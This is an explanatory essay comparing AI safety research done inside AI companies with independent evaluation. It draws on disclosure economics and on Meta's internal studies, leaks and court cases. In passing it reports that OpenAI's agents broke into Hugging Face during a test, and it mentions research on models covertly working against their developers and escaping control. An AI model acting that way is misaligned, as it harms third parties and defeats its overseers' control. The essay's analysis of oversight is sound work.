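# Independent AI safety research and research inside AI companies, with lessons from social-media platforms

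## Company research and independent research: what the terms mean

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it takes place inside the companies that build the most capable systems. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and also builds AI models. Universities, nonprofit organisations and government institutes study the same systems from outside, usually with far fewer resources. Details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies, as Scripps News pointed out in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* in November 2026.

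An AI company that studies the harm its own product may do often publishes its findings in a system card, the document it releases with a new model to report its tests and known risks. A card that reports a dangerous behaviour is decent evidence that the behaviour exists, because a company gains little by inventing faults in its own product (though a frightening capability can also serve as advertising). A card that reports no problem is much harder to interpret, because a reader cannot tell from the card alone whether the company searched hard and there was nothing to find, its staff searched in the wrong place, or they found something and left it out.

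*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how tobacco and asbestos companies concealed research on their products for decades, and predicts much the same for social media, search engines and AI. Because this prediction is based on other industries, it doesn't establish whether any particular AI company is concealing research.

### Four parts of independence

Company research is research by a company's employees on the risks of its products, and independent research is research by people the company does not employ. Specialists also use the terms first-party and third-party, and *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how to report flaws in AI systems, adds a second party between them, meaning outsiders who work under contract to the company. Much of the research consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards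 hold.

Employment is a crude test of independence, because people outside a company can still depend on it. A consultant may live on the company's fees, and a professor's experiment may stop if the company closes her account. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from what evaluators are able to do. They should be able to use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and tell others what they found, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. The paper adds two conditions: evaluators need the means to run and repeat the tests, and they must be able to keep testing over time.

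In practice, whether research is independent depends mostly on who pays, who chooses the question, who grants access and who controls publication. At present, the company often does all four. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the makers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) hold the data, the logs and the models. These companies can therefore largely dictate what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays and what gets published.

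Money is the easiest part of independence to see. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, that do other significant business with one, or that accept any reward tied to their findings. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want pay kept separate from results, but they think this isn't enough by itself, because an auditor on a flat fee can still suspect that the next contract depends on a favorable report. Adan and colleagues also consider support in kind. They say an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant while it lasts, but only partly controls free credits from a model's provider, because the provider can take them back.

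The choice of question matters because a test covers only what somebody thought, or was willing, to ask about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the version of OpenAI's safety framework then in force, under which OpenAI would work with outside testers if it deemed that a release warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". An outsider working on those terms may do honest work without ever examining the risk that matters.

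Anyone with an account has black-box access to a public model, which means they can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its internals, its training data or the records of how people use it. Deeper access requires the company's consent, usually in a contract whose terms the public rarely sees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the independence of the result.

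A company that concedes the other three points can still control publication. Editorial control is the power to approve, change or block what an assessor publishes, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to keep all of it. Redaction is the removal of confidential material before a report appears. It gives a company some editorial control if the company decides what counts as confidential.

A researcher can have some of these four parts without the others, so the word "independent" alone conveys very little. The table gives the usual position for four kinds of researcher.

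| | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team inside a company | The company | The company | The company, more deeply than for anyone else | The company |
| University group testing a public model | The university or a grant-giver, sometimes with company credits | The group | The company, on the same terms as for any customer | The group |
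| Nonprofit evaluator invited into a company | Donors, with free use of models from the company | The evaluator, within what the company agrees to open | The company | The evaluator, after company redactions |
| Government institute testing an unreleased model | Taxpayers | The institute, within an agreed scope | The company, usually by voluntary agreement | The institute, within agreed terms |

Some companies have an internal audit department that is somewhat separate from the product teams, and call it independent. Brundage and colleagues disagree, because they think such a department is too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance, even if it is useful to the board.

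The university group is the freest of the four on three counts, but it depends on an account with the AI company. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined the policies of seven leading developers of generative AI and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. In July 2023, many AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than a year later, according to Stanford HAI, leading companies' terms of service still prohibited outside safety research, and researchers who broke those terms risked a ban or worse. A group can avoid this problem by downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has released for anyone to copy, but many of the most capable models are not open-weight.

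The best example of the nonprofit type is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous that makes them. It is funded by donors and takes no fees from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported METR's disclosure that this access gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. METR also disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees.

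In autumn 2026 METR spent about 11 weeks on internal data that Anthropic supplied, to estimate how fast the company's research was speeding up. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", but accepted that the redactions make its work harder for others to check. METR could therefore reach its own conclusions, while Anthropic controlled how much of the reasoning readers could follow. METR also tests models that anyone can use, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did the same month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, so one organisation can move between rows of the table from project to project.

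Three other evaluators do related work. Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce is a nonprofit research group whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, focuses on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo, METR, Transluce and a company called Goodfire agreed in November 2026 to examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

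The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, is the leading example of the fourth kind. It is publicly funded, so it does not depend on the companies' budgets, but a government has interests of its own. UK AISI has written that outside evaluators play a crucial role in "promoting trusted adoption of AI", an aim the companies share. Public status also does not guarantee control over the work. In a joint exercise of several national institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any model itself, and cannot say whether it could have repeated the evaluation alone.

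### What each side can do that the other cannot

Critics of company research should first acknowledge that much of it is work nobody else could do. A company can test a system long before release, and some systems never reach the public. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer may keep a dangerous model for internal use or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails. Tests of the public product don't cover these versions. McCandlish made a similar point about the pace of progress, which outsiders struggle to judge because most of the research happens inside the companies.

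Companies also hold the usage records. An outsider can show that it is possible to coax a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, but the company can use its logs to find out how often this happens, to whom, and whether a fix made any difference. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They conclude that only developers can report with authority on where training data came from, the labour of content moderators, and costs and infrastructure.

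Company researchers also have the computing power and time to retrain a model with one part of its training changed and see whether the bad behaviour goes away. This is about as close to a controlled experiment as the field gets. A policy researcher at the evaluation group Palisade Research told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, counted only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Many of the people with the skills to evaluate models work for AI companies or used to.

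Most importantly, company staff can find a fault, change the training and test the model again before anyone outside the company has used it, while outsiders can only report the fault and hope it gets fixed. Staff can also study in full material that shouldn't be published, such as a working method for bypassing a safeguard. Many questions would therefore go unstudied without company research.

The case for outside research starts from the fact that readers have little reason to take a company's word. Brundage and colleagues write that company statements are based on access but lack credibility, while outsiders without a conflict of interest often lack the access they need. They name two weaknesses of self-testing, which are that a company cannot foresee everything its product will do after release and that it is trying to ship the product it is testing. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation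 company Humane Intelligence, said in a speech summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Outsiders are also more numerous and more varied than any one company's staff, and *FLARE-AI* adds that they can respond quickly when a new problem surfaces. In Reuel and colleagues' sample, outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance across groups more broadly and more rigorously than developers did. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, accepts that outside assessment can confirm safety claims and supply missing expertise, with the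 qualifier "where appropriate".

Much of this advocacy comes from people who do outside evaluation for a living. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, lists staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among its many authors. Anyone who is skeptical when a company praises its own tests should be somewhat skeptical here too, though the argument could still be right.

### Why social media is the usual comparison, and where it fails

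Social-media platforms faced the same question before AI companies did. They too had research staff, private data on enormous numbers of people and a commercial interest in the answers. Leaked studies from inside Facebook later let the public compare what the company knew with what it had said. Much less evidence of that kind is public so far about AI companies. Meta is in both businesses, and some of the complaints are nearly identical. For example, Vykhrest (2025), who once worked on safety at TikTok, points in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* to the lawsuits over teenagers who died by suicide after talking to AI companions.

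*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares generative AI and social media on 21 features and finds that they share 12. Both record what users do, adapt to them, learn from data and make decisions through opaque processes. The other nine features differ. For example, users converse with a chatbot itself, while a social media platform connects them to one another. Appel judges that, for regulation, the differences are mostly of degree. However, she is writing about content moderation, the control of what words and images people see, which is where the two are most alike.

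Much of what people post on social media is public, whereas chatbot conversations are private, as Stanford HAI notes, so outside researchers cannot see how a chatbot responds to other users. But they can ask a public model the same question a thousand times and vary one word, a kind of repeated test they cannot run on a social media platform's feed.

The law differs too. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, point out that American law generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, and that legal experts largely expect no such shield for the output of a chatbot. (Both sit on the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, and their praise for Meta's openness to outside oversight should be read with that in mind.)

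The comparison is weakest in the kind of harm being studied. Research on platforms mostly concerns users' wellbeing and the quality of public debate, and millions of people are already affected, so researchers can survey them or run experiments with them. Much AI safety research concerns harms that have not happened, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its operators' control. Researchers have no injured population to study, so they have to ask what a system could do under conditions that may never arise. If a company plays down such a risk, outsiders cannot use health statistics to show that it is wrong.

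Other AI harms arise before a product has any users. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The break-in came out of one of OpenAI's tests and the victim was a third party, so a survey of ChatGPT's users would not have detected it.

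## Why a company may not look for harm, or not publish it

A clean system card poses a puzzle that economists have studied in a more general form since the early 1980s. A seller knows more about a product than the buyers do, and can withhold that information but cannot lie about it. Economists first concluded that withholding it doesn't help the seller.

### Why silence should give a seller away

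Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may print any true statement on the box, or nothing. Suppose he prints "at least six apples". If the box held seven, he could have charged more by printing "at least seven", so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label holds no apples. Buyers always assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller can do no better than print the true number.

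Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can report or withhold each one. The buyer treats anything missing as bad news, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. If AI companies were in this position, they would publish without a law requiring it, because a company that had tested a model for dangerous abilities and published nothing would look as bad as one that had published a failing result.

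Both results need strong assumptions. The seller's statements have to be true, which Grossman ensures by assuming that anyone can check them afterwards at no cost. Buyers also have to know that the seller has the information. Milgrom says explicitly that his buyer can, in effect, verify the sentence "I have reported everything I know." He left open the case in which the buyer cannot tell how much data the seller has.

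Milgrom examined a case in which the buyer can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable pieces, as many as the buyer can absorb. People who read only the summary of a long system card are in roughly that buyer's position.

### When nobody knows whether the company looked

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would not damage the business if released. One explanation is that outsiders often cannot tell whether a manager has the information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analysed the same situation. Investors who hear nothing do not know whether the managers lack information or have bad news, so managers disclose only some of the information they have.

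Suppose there is a 30% chance that a chatbot makes some users' depression worse, and a study would show for certain whether it does. The company publishes the result only if it is reassuring. Let *q* be the probability that the company does the study.

The company is silent in two situations. Either the chatbot is harmful, which has a probability of 0.30 whether or not anyone studied it, or the chatbot is harmless and nobody studied it, which has a probability of 0.70 × (1 − *q*). By Bayes's rule, the public's estimate after hearing nothing should be:

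P(harm | silence) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × (1 − *q*))

If *q* is 0.6, the public's estimate of the chance of harm after silence is 0.30/0.58, or about 52%. If *q* is 0.1, it is 0.30/0.93, or about 32%, barely above the initial 30%. If everyone knows that the company did the study, the public can be certain from its silence that there is harm, as with Grossman's apples.

| Chance that the company does the study | How often it publishes a reassuring result | Public's estimate of harm after silence |
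|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 32% |
| 60% | 42% | 52% |
| 100%, and the public knows it | 70% | 100% |

So rarely looking for harm protects a company, because the public can then infer almost nothing from its silence. But the company can also rarely publish good news, and the public's estimate, averaged over silence and good news, is 30% in every row of the table. Not looking therefore benefits the company only if it fears a high estimate more than it values a low one.

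Suppose a regulator steps in, or parents take the chatbot away, once the estimated chance that it is harmful passes 50%. The company that studies the question 60% of the time triggers this reaction in 58% of cases, while the company that studies it 10% of the time never does, even though its product is harmful just as often.

The example assumes that the study is never wrong and that the company cannot fake a result or prove that it didn't look. It also assumes that the public knows the 30%, *q* and that the company buries bad results, though the real public probably knows less. The weakest assumption is that the company is equally likely to study a harmful product and a safe one. If its staff avoid the study because they suspect harm, then not looking is evidence of harm, and 32% is too low.

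### Registering studies, and the incentive not to start them

If doubt about whether a study exists protects a company, public registration can remove that doubt. A company that has to register a study before it sees the results cannot later pretend that there was no study. Dye's model in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* supports this. In the model, investors may find out whether a firm has received information, and the more likely they are to find out, the worse the news the firm will disclose. Medicine strengthened its registries of clinical trials partly to stop misleading presentations of research. Journals that publish research on technology do not typically require registration, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*.

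The same paper points out that a technology company often already has the data, so it can run the analysis privately and see the result before deciding whether to register the study. Registration works only if it happens before anyone at the company has seen the result, and outsiders would struggle to check that.

The bigger difficulty is that a company can choose not to start the study. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If the law makes them publish whatever they learn, fewer of them investigate, because the information is worth less to them. If they may keep quiet, more of them investigate, because they can publish good news and withhold bad news. Customers then see more of the good news and none of the bad. Either rule can be better for society, depending on the numbers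 used in the model.

In other models, too, disclosure rules can discourage research. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is mandatory. In Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also the search for information, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting. In a 2009 model by Henry, summarised in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023), working in secret can lead a sender to do more research, to counter the suspicion that it is hiding something. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) discusses cases in which the audience is worse off when it can watch the evidence being gathered.

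Whether rarely looking protects a company depends on whether it can keep bad results secret. In Polinsky and Shavell's voluntary regime it can, so it has nothing to lose by looking except the cost of the study. In practice, employees leak studies and courts order companies to hand them over. A company that expects this is closer to the mandatory regime, even if the law doesn't require it to publish, and has the same reason not to look.

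Court documents from a case against Meta seem to show the company avoiding research that might find harm. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) describes how Meta's researchers wanted to follow young people's emotional health over a long period, in partnership with the University of Chicago, and the company's lawyers resisted. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve the study if it included only questions about social support and positive outcomes, and whether they could do a long-term study that wasn't specifically about the use of Facebook or Instagram. O'Connor, a philosopher of science and a co-author of *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, thinks the lawyers were worried about what the study might find. She quotes only the researchers' messages about this study, so the lawyers' reasons are partly her inference, but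 it is hard to think of an innocent reason to prefer a survey limited to questions about benefits.

Registration therefore covers only studies that take place, and something else has to make sure that they do. A regulator can require tests, but it has to know which ones to ask for. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic.

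Alternatively, outsiders can do the study themselves, which may also prompt the company to publish evidence it already had. In Jung and Kwon's model, when investors learn bad news independently, managers sometimes publish information they had been withholding to show that things are not as bad as investors feared.

### Influence without fraud

A company can also shape what outside scientists conclude without anyone faking or hiding anything. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, cardiologists hoped that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test them. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and cost far more.

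Drug companies funded the quicker method. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration should judge such drugs, and when Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects, they cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after he took industry money. But funded researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels, until researchers without industry money used the quicker method too. In 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the odds of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

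To rule out the possibility that money had corrupted these researchers without their noticing, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 scientists whose beliefs funding cannot affect. The scientists choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and the sponsor's, which works 45%. Each scientist keeps testing whichever treatment she thinks is better, and updates her beliefs based on her own results and her colleagues'. Each also has a method that makes a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. When a scientist leaves, a newcomer replaces her and learns a method from someone already there, most likely someone productive.

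All the company does is pay for extra trials by any scientist whose method exaggerates its product's success rate by more than three percentage points. Those scientists then supply more of the shared data and train more of the newcomers, which makes the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. The effect grows with the amount the company spends, and disappears if all the scientists use the same method, because the company then has nobody to favour.

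Public funding can worsen the bias that company funding creates. When Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their model that rewarded the most productive scientists, it often rewarded those the company had already made productive. The funder did better when it ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that a real funder could identify those trials, since scientists often fail to disclose where their money comes from. They also object that no company knows in advance how favourable a scientist's results will be, so they built a model in which the company learns this over time. The bias still appeared, though a funder that gave out grants at random seemed to counteract it.

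Reviews of medical research have found that industry-sponsored studies are more likely to favour the sponsor, yet score at least as well on quality as independent ones. A reviewer who looks only for sloppy work would therefore miss the problem. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes a feedback effect in which a company's funding adds favourable results to the literature and the company then circulates those results selectively.

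Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how much of a real field's opinion it explains. For social media, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) has since measured researchers' ties to the industry. In AI research, free model credits or early access could act like the extra trials in the simulations, because they let the chosen researchers run more experiments than their colleagues.

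### Tobacco, oil, sugar and technology

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes how asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung damage, because their own employees had it. In the late 1970s, Exxon made remarkably accurate predictions of rising temperatures. Neither industry could fix the problem and keep its profits, and neither disclosed what it had found.

Tobacco and soft-drink companies also paid for research on other causes of diseases linked to their products. Tobacco companies promoted work on asbestos and lung cancer, and Coca-Cola funded work on obesity and lack of exercise. Such research can be sound, and even important, and still draw attention away from the sponsor's product. Reviews of the evidence by researchers with soft-drink funding were also much more likely than other reviews to find no clear link between sugar and obesity.

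The paper finds similar patterns at technology companies. Meta has published research suggesting that Facebook helps people cope with grief, live longer and turn out to vote. According to the paper, each finding may be true, but there is no known published research by Facebook on measures against harmful content that failed or backfired. A company that had tried many such measures would presumably have had some failures.

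They also compare the statistical standards applied to benefits and to harms. An internal Meta study of wellbeing counted a benefit as significant at the lenient threshold of *p* < 0.1. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter test for possible harms. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a raw *p*-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised this to 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect. The corrected value would still have counted as significant in the wellbeing study. But the correction is good practice, so the better complaint is about the lenient threshold for benefits.

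These precedents show that companies can bury evidence for decades, but not how often they do so. They are the worst cases, and people remember them because the harm was real and the documents came out. An industry that studied its product thoroughly and found nothing would leave no scandal to cite. The paper treats leaks from technology companies as signs of a much larger volume of suppressed research, which is plausible, but people who leak documents tend to choose the most damaging ones.

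Silence from technology companies is more suspicious than silence from tobacco companies, because platforms and chatbot companies record what their users do as part of normal business, while a cigarette maker had to commission a study to learn what its product did to people. For anything that shows up in those records, such as how often users mention suicide, *q* is probably close to 1, and the public should treat silence as evidence of bad findings. For slow changes in mood that only a survey over several years would detect, *q* could easily be 0.1.

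### Customers, staff and the biases of outsiders

Defenders of company research can reply that companies benefit from candour. In Grossman's second model, which covers products whose quality nobody can verify, buyers infer that a seller who refuses to offer a full warranty has a poor product. An AI company that accepted liability for harm, or bought insurance against it, would be doing something similar to offering a warranty. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if a firm has to pay for all the harm its product does, customers no longer need to know the risk, because the firm's price reflects what it knows. Repeat business should also encourage candour. Grossman assumed a seller who would never meet the same buyers again, because such a seller has the strongest motive to mislead.

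This reply depends on customers being alert to possible harm and on someone being able to trace the harm to the product. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, find that companies are less likely to disclose when more consumers are unaware that the product might have bad effects. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that even a small fraction of naively optimistic customers raises profits on both safer and less safe products and weakens the incentive to disclose. The reply also doesn't cover people who never bought the product. Hugging Face was not a customer in OpenAI's test, so it could not have protected itself by buying from another company.

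Staff are a stronger check because they may resign or talk to the press, though they take a risk when they do. Technology companies generally require their scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements and get approval before publishing. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* says that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on problems with large language models.

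But staff can only leak a study that exists, so the threat of leaks gives a company worried about exposure another reason not to look for harm. Suppose that in the chatbot example half of all buried results leak. Leaks then expose 30% of harmful products if the company does the study 60% of the time, but 5% if it does the study 10% of the time.

The last reply is that outsiders also have funders and convictions, as critics of industry concede. O'Connor writes that scientists with social commitments, such as to feminism or patriarchy, sometimes unconsciously make design choices that yield the findings they want. The sponsor in Holman and Bruner's simulation also need not be a company. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophe could bias a field in the same way by funding researchers whose methods tend to find danger.

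Outside researchers' biases do less damage if they point in different directions, which requires several funders with different views. An outside researcher who plays down or exaggerates a risk also cannot stop a rival from publishing the opposite conclusion, whereas a company that requires approval for its scientists' papers can block any of those papers.

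## What platforms' own documents showed, and what courts did with them

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left and passed them to American regulators and *The Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026), state attorneys general then investigated, and 29 states sued Meta in 2023. That case and many others forced Meta to hand over far more documents than Haugen had taken.

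With his lab at New York University, Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who argues that social media harms adolescents, has launched a public archive of Meta's internal research. The newsletter selfctrl counted more than 35 studies in it, from whistleblowers and state lawsuits. The archive can't show how often Meta's research found harm, because whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers selected the documents before Haidt made his own selection. Nobody outside Meta knows how many studies it has done.

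### The Instagram studies that Haugen leaked

*Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes all 19 studies in the documents submitted with Haugen's complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. For the best-known studies, from 2019 and 2020, Instagram's researchers interviewed about 40 teenagers, surveyed about 2,500 in the United States and Britain, and separately surveyed more than 20,000 users in several countries.

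Of the teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse. In a slide for colleagues, this became the claim that Instagram worsens body-image problems for one in three teenage girls, which is easy to read as a claim about all girls. Of the teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, 6% in the United States and 13% in Britain traced them to Instagram. Meta replied that they made up about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed. Even 1% of Instagram's teenage users would be a very large number of people, if those teenagers were right about the cause.

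But the teenagers may have been wrong, because the researchers asked them to judge Instagram's effect on themselves and had no comparison group of similar teenagers who didn't use it. A girl who already feels bad about her body may spend more time looking at pictures of models, and then blame the pictures for a feeling she had anyway. She may also fail to notice a real effect.

Meta's main defence in 2021 was that the same research covered 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness, and that on 11 of them more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. This is a fair correction to the headlines, but the good and bad results both rely on the girls' own judgement of how Instagram affected them, so Meta can't dismiss only the bad ones as opinion.

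Project Daisy, the other subject of the Harvard paper, was an attempt to reduce the pressure of "likes" by hiding the count from other users. Instagram could test this with an experiment, because it could hide the counts for some people and not for others. According to the *Journal*, staff told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in 2020 that the test had not changed overall measures of well-being. Instagram later offered hidden counts as an option anyway. The public learned of the result from a leak. When Meta settled with the states in August 2026, it agreed to hide like counts on teenagers' posts, a measure that its own experiment had found to have little effect on well-being.

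### A survey of 238,000 users

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, returned as a consultant in 2019 to work on well-being at Instagram. In a 2021 survey, the company gave about 238,000 Instagram users a list of bad experiences and asked which had happened to them in the past seven days. Thirteen percent of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram that week.

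This design is much better than asking people why they are unhappy, because a girl is more likely to know whether somebody propositioned her that week than what makes her sad. But people chose whether to answer, and those who had had a bad week may have been more likely to do so. The 13% figure doesn't separate advances by adult strangers from advances by classmates, and a survey of Instagram users can't show whether teenagers elsewhere receive fewer.

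Meta's public reports made bad experiences look much rarer, because they measured the share of all views that were of rule-breaking posts. Suppose that one view in 2,000 (0.05%) is of a bullying post, and that a teenager looks at 300 posts a day. In a week she sees 2,100 posts, and on average about one of them is bullying. If such posts turn up at random, 65% of teenagers like her will see at least one that week. A company could publish 0.05% while its own survey gave 65%, and both figures would be correct. Counting posts also misses private messages, where many sexual advances presumably arrive.

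Béjar centred his testimony on this gap. He told a federal court that Meta's studies found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than the company acknowledged in public, as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has objected that self-report surveys are notoriously problematic. The 13% is therefore best treated as approximate, but that is a poor reason for keeping the survey private, since Meta could have published it with the caveats or repeated it with a better sample.

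### Public statements beside internal figures

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services and publish those assessments. *Measuring Risk*, a report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Meta's and TikTok's assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. According to the institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design*, the comparison showed a consistent gap between the companies' public claims about safety and their own data. The share of minors who used tools such as screen-time limits and break reminders was often below 2%, and the companies largely left such figures out of their public communications.

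The table's internal figures on break reminders and predators come from the institute. The TikTok figures come from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, and the figures on compulsive use come from a brief for American school districts suing several platforms.

| Subject | What the company told the public | What its own data showed |
|---|---|---|
| "Take a Break" reminders on Instagram | Meta promoted the feature as a way to help teenagers close the app | Meta predicted, accurately, that 99% of teenagers would not opt in to such features |
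| Predators on Instagram | A Meta lawyer told jurors that its apps exist to connect friends and family | Instagram's suggestions of accounts to follow linked nearly 2 million minors with adult groomers in three months, and 22% of the suggestions led to a follow request |
| TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers | TikTok announced it in 2023 as a default for users under 18 | In a test, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107 |
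| Compulsive use of Facebook | Meta put "problematic use" at no more than 3.1% of American users | In the same survey of 20,000 people, 58% had at least a mild problem |

A tool that 2% of teenagers use can't do much for teenagers as a group. If it halved the time those 2% spent on the app, total use would fall by about 1%. The prediction about break reminders is more damaging than the low uptake, because it means Meta expected the tool to fail as long as it was optional.

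The figures on compulsive use are less clear. Most of the 58% had only mild problems, and a headline calling them all addicts would mislead people at least as badly as the 3.1% figure did. Meta could have avoided both mistakes by publishing the whole distribution.

The institute's comparison also has a weakness that its press release doesn't mention. It compares documents that plaintiffs' lawyers chose for American cases with reports that the companies wrote for European regulators, so the years and countries may not match. It also covers only two companies. TikTok, Google and Snap are defendants in the same litigation, but The Straits Times' *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* noted that the allegations against them were generally less detailed than those against Meta. Meta may have behaved worse, but it may also have studied its users more thoroughly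 than its rivals did, and so left more for lawyers to find.

### The New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts

On 24 March 2026, after a nearly seven-week trial, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer-protection law. According to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026), the jurors agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation and effects on children's mental health. ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* reports that the jurors counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

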